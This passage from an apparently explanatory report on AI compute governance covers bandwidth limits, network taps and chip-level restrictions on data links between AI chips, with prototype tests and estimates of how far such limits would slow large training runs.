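The quickest method is to add network equipment at declared sites. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes putting a traffic shaper, a device that limits the data rate, at the edge of each pod of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each pod could send and receive up to 1 Gbit/s. A router would assign users' requests to pods at random, which would make it hard for one pod to pass data to another. When it published the design, Lucid Computing had not yet built it or had anyone attack it. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo Design has a working prototype of a limiter for individual server trays.

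In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project wrote as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The verification plan would physically remove the fast network that carries gradients between server racks. The slower network for prompts and answers would stay, but its bandwidth would need a cap because it could otherwise carry a good deal of training traffic.

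Unlike a limiter, which only needs to measure the volume of data, a network tap copies the data passing through a cable so that a verifier can later check what it was. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a draft system in which the operator keeps the data and the taps give the verifier only hashes, short fingerprints that reveal nothing about the content. The verifier then picks random samples, which the operator has to submit for checking in an isolated facility. Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

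Taps are at the prototype stage. Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* examines what a hashing device behind a tap should record, for example whole packets or only their contents. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists open hardware questions, including whether an optical signal needs amplifying after a tap splits it and whether manufacturers could make enough taps in time. Cankaya suggests starting with a demonstration at an inference-only site.

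The third option is to build the limit into the chips. In a "fixed set", each chip communicates at full speed only with partners chosen in advance, so a buyer couldn't join several sets into a large cluster. BIS once asked for comments on a related idea, which would have limited communication outside an authorised pod to less than 1 gigabyte (GB) per second. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets as one way to make exported chips less useful in restricted regions or for prohibited purposes.

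No existing chip combines fast links within a fixed set with enforced limits on links outside it. The H100 already has fast links within a group, but nothing forces its outside links to be slow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates limits built into chips as speculative and limits on outside equipment as achievable in the near term. Fixed sets would also not restrict chips already in use, such as the 150,000 in the five-campus example.

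### The first tests

MIRI's *Announcing*, a call for research fellows, includes among its research topics how secure and effective interconnect limits would be and how to implement them. MIRI's Aaron Scher supervised Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, which used four Nvidia A100 chips in two servers.

Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers. Text generation averaged around 10 KB per second. Image generation peaked at about 700 KB per second, the closest any generation task came to the proposed limit of 1 MB per second. Video generation sent less than image generation because each clip took much longer to compute.

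They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters using DiLoCo, synchronising every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The updates still arrived in bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, far above anything the inference tests produced, and the monitoring software raised an alert.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only the original form of DiLoCo. Streaming versions spread their traffic over time, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test one. Their monitor also runs on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could falsify its reports. That may be acceptable for a company that wants to show good faith, but a treaty between rivals would need equipment that the operator can't alter.

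The tests also showed that loading a model onto the chips breaks the limit, even if the chips will only serve users. At 1 MB per second, a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter would take over 11 days to load. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exempting approved models, which could be loaded from a server that the verifier trusts.

They set out the experiments that are still missing, in order of priority:

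1. Repeat the tests on newer chips with the fast internal links that production clusters use.
2. Have specialists try to defeat the limit, and develop monitoring that an operator can't falsify.
3. Look for legitimate inference that needs unusually fast links, and for dangerous training that needs unusually little communication.
4. Test more kinds of work.
5. Find a way to calculate a suitable limit without first running every workload for a long time.

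The third item matters most for distributed training, because a limit works only if it falls between the two amounts of traffic. The tests left out research experiments, which use much of the computing at AI companies, and non-AI uses such as weather simulation.

### Proposed limits and the five-campus run

MIRI's draft treaty uses 25 Gbit/s as one test of whether chips belong to the same cluster. In ordinary training, each campus has to send 25.6 terabits at every step. If a government capped each campus's outside connection at 25 Gbit/s, sending that data would take 1,024 seconds instead of at most 10, and the 90-day run would last about 25 years.

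A 25 Gbit/s cap would block the older training method but not the newer low-communication method, which needs 6.4 Gbit/s or less.

Limits around smaller groups are stricter. The table applies each limit to a trillion-parameter model. Its last column assumes that each group can hold the whole model and that groups exchange 4-bit updates every 100 steps, which requires about 8 Gbit/s per group when there are many groups.

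| Limit | Applied to | Status | Time to send one 16-bit gradient | Low-communication training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s | A campus | Hypothetical cap | 11 minutes | Not slowed |
| 8 Gbit/s (1 GB per second) | An authorised pod | Idea that BIS put out for comment | 33 minutes | Hardly slowed |
| 1 Gbit/s | A pod of 72 chips | Lucid Computing's design | 4.4 hours | About 8 times slower |
| 8 Mbit/s (1 MB per second) | A server | Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype | 23 days | About 1,000 times slower |

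The strictest limit still looks effective, though less so than the table suggests if developers can compress their updates further. Updates in the Covenant-72B run were about 146 times smaller than full 32-bit ones. With the same compression and schedule, a trillion-parameter run under the 8 Mbit/s limit would be roughly 90 times slower. The method has been shown to work only with about 20 copies of a much smaller model, so it may do worse at this scale.

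But 8 Mbit/s may be too strict for ordinary service. Sarbakysh and Moskvin themselves estimate that a busy 72-chip pod needs slightly more than that for text alone. Lucid Computing calculates that a pod processing many images could need 30 to 60 MB per second, so it chose a limit 125 times higher.

At that speed, Lucid Computing also has to rely on memory limits. It sizes each pod to serve a model of about 6 trillion parameters. When training a model ten times larger, a single copy would fill the memory of 36 to 71 pods, which would have to exchange data constantly. Lucid Computing estimates that the run would need at least 350 times the usual computing. A run of 10^27 operations, which would normally take about 32,000 chips three months, would then occupy 720,000 chips for around four years.

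An AI model produced these estimates, and no experiment has tested them. They also apply only to models larger than those the pods are built to serve, not to a model that fits in one pod, and a more capable model isn't necessarily larger. Whether the trillion-parameter model in the example fits in one pod depends on the chips. Training it would take 8 terabytes of memory under Lucid Computing's lowest assumption of 8 bytes per parameter. A pod of 72 H100s has 5.8 terabytes, but a pod of 72 GB200s has 13.5. An overseer would have to shrink the pods as chips gained memory.

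### Reinforcement learning

Limits on data links are much less effective against reinforcement learning, because most of its computation is inference, which the limits are meant to allow. Only the chips that update the model need fast links.

That makes undeclared chips a bigger problem, because if the monitored pods can do most of the work, a small number of chips outside the system could matter a great deal. An overseer can't assume there are none, since intelligence agencies' past estimates of rivals' hidden weapons had a median error of around 15%.

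The limit slows the delivery of updated models to the pods, but reinforcement learning tolerates delay. The incoming limit may also have to rise, because AI agents that watch screens or video take in far more data than chatbots.

For a link limit to slow reinforcement learning substantially, overseers would probably need to add at least one of these measures:

- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computing or memory;
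- a complete wipe of the chips' memory every few minutes, after which only approved models can be loaded;
- checks that rerun a sample of the answers so exactly that less than 0.01% of the outgoing data could be anything else.

These figures are rough calculations, and they are hard to meet. Current prototypes for rerunning answers leave about 1% of the data unexplained, 100 times the allowed amount. In a first test by Amodo Design, wiping one rack took about 24 hours and seems to have left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Better prototypes may arrive soon, particularly for the first and third measures.

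Even a system that met one of these conditions might delay developers by only a year or so, until they found training methods that worked within its limits. The delay would be shorter if AI systems did much of that research. A year could still be valuable if governments used it to develop stronger checks, such as security features in the chips.

### Uses that remain

A strict limit would still make large-scale pretraining more expensive and probably less effective. If the five campuses consisted of 2,083 pods and each pod trained its own copy of the model between exchanges, Epoch AI's trend implies that the run would need about 4.4 times as much compute as an ordinary one. Slow links would also add delays. However, a limit wouldn't stop a developer from training small models inside single pods, so research on better algorithms could continue.

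Limits on data links fit a treaty that pauses large training runs, or an export licence that allows chips to be used only for inference. They fit badly with the laws in the EU, California and New York, because those laws allow frontier training and attach duties to it. A general limit would stop the American developer in the five-campus example from doing something lawful. Regulators could exempt licensed training sites, but they would then need other ways to check what those sites were doing.

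Companies have their own reason to install similar equipment, since it helps protect model weights from theft. Copying out a trillion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter would take 11 minutes over a 25 Gbit/s connection, but 23 days at 8 Mbit/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Anthropic already limits outgoing data as part of its security. A company that has installed such devices to prevent theft could later let an outside verifier read them at little extra cost.

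Measuring traffic is useful even without a cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could set up basic monitoring in a couple of weeks, and the records needn't reveal what users wrote. An inspector could compare the records with the declared workload and with power meter readings. If a site declared as an inference service used power like a training cluster and exchanged far more data than its users' text could account for, the inspector would have good reason to ask for its logs. The evidence is weaker at the edge of a large campus, where training traffic and user traffic can be about the same size.

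### Ordinary internet connections

These designs all apply to groups of AI chips, usually at sites that inspectors can enter, and none would cap ordinary internet connections. Douillard notes that existing links between data centres can provide the 2 to 5 Gbit/s that Google's four-region run used. A cap on internet connections would therefore have to be lower than speeds that many businesses buy today.

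The cap would have to be lower still to match the prototype's 8 Mbit/s. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 Mbit/s, so a general cap of 8 Mbit/s would cut household upload speeds by almost 90%. Hospitals, film studios and ordinary cloud services would lose far more, although hardly any of them train large models. The cap would also have no effect on a training run inside a single campus. Mueller's objection about controlling the world's computing infrastructure would be a fair criticism of such a cap.
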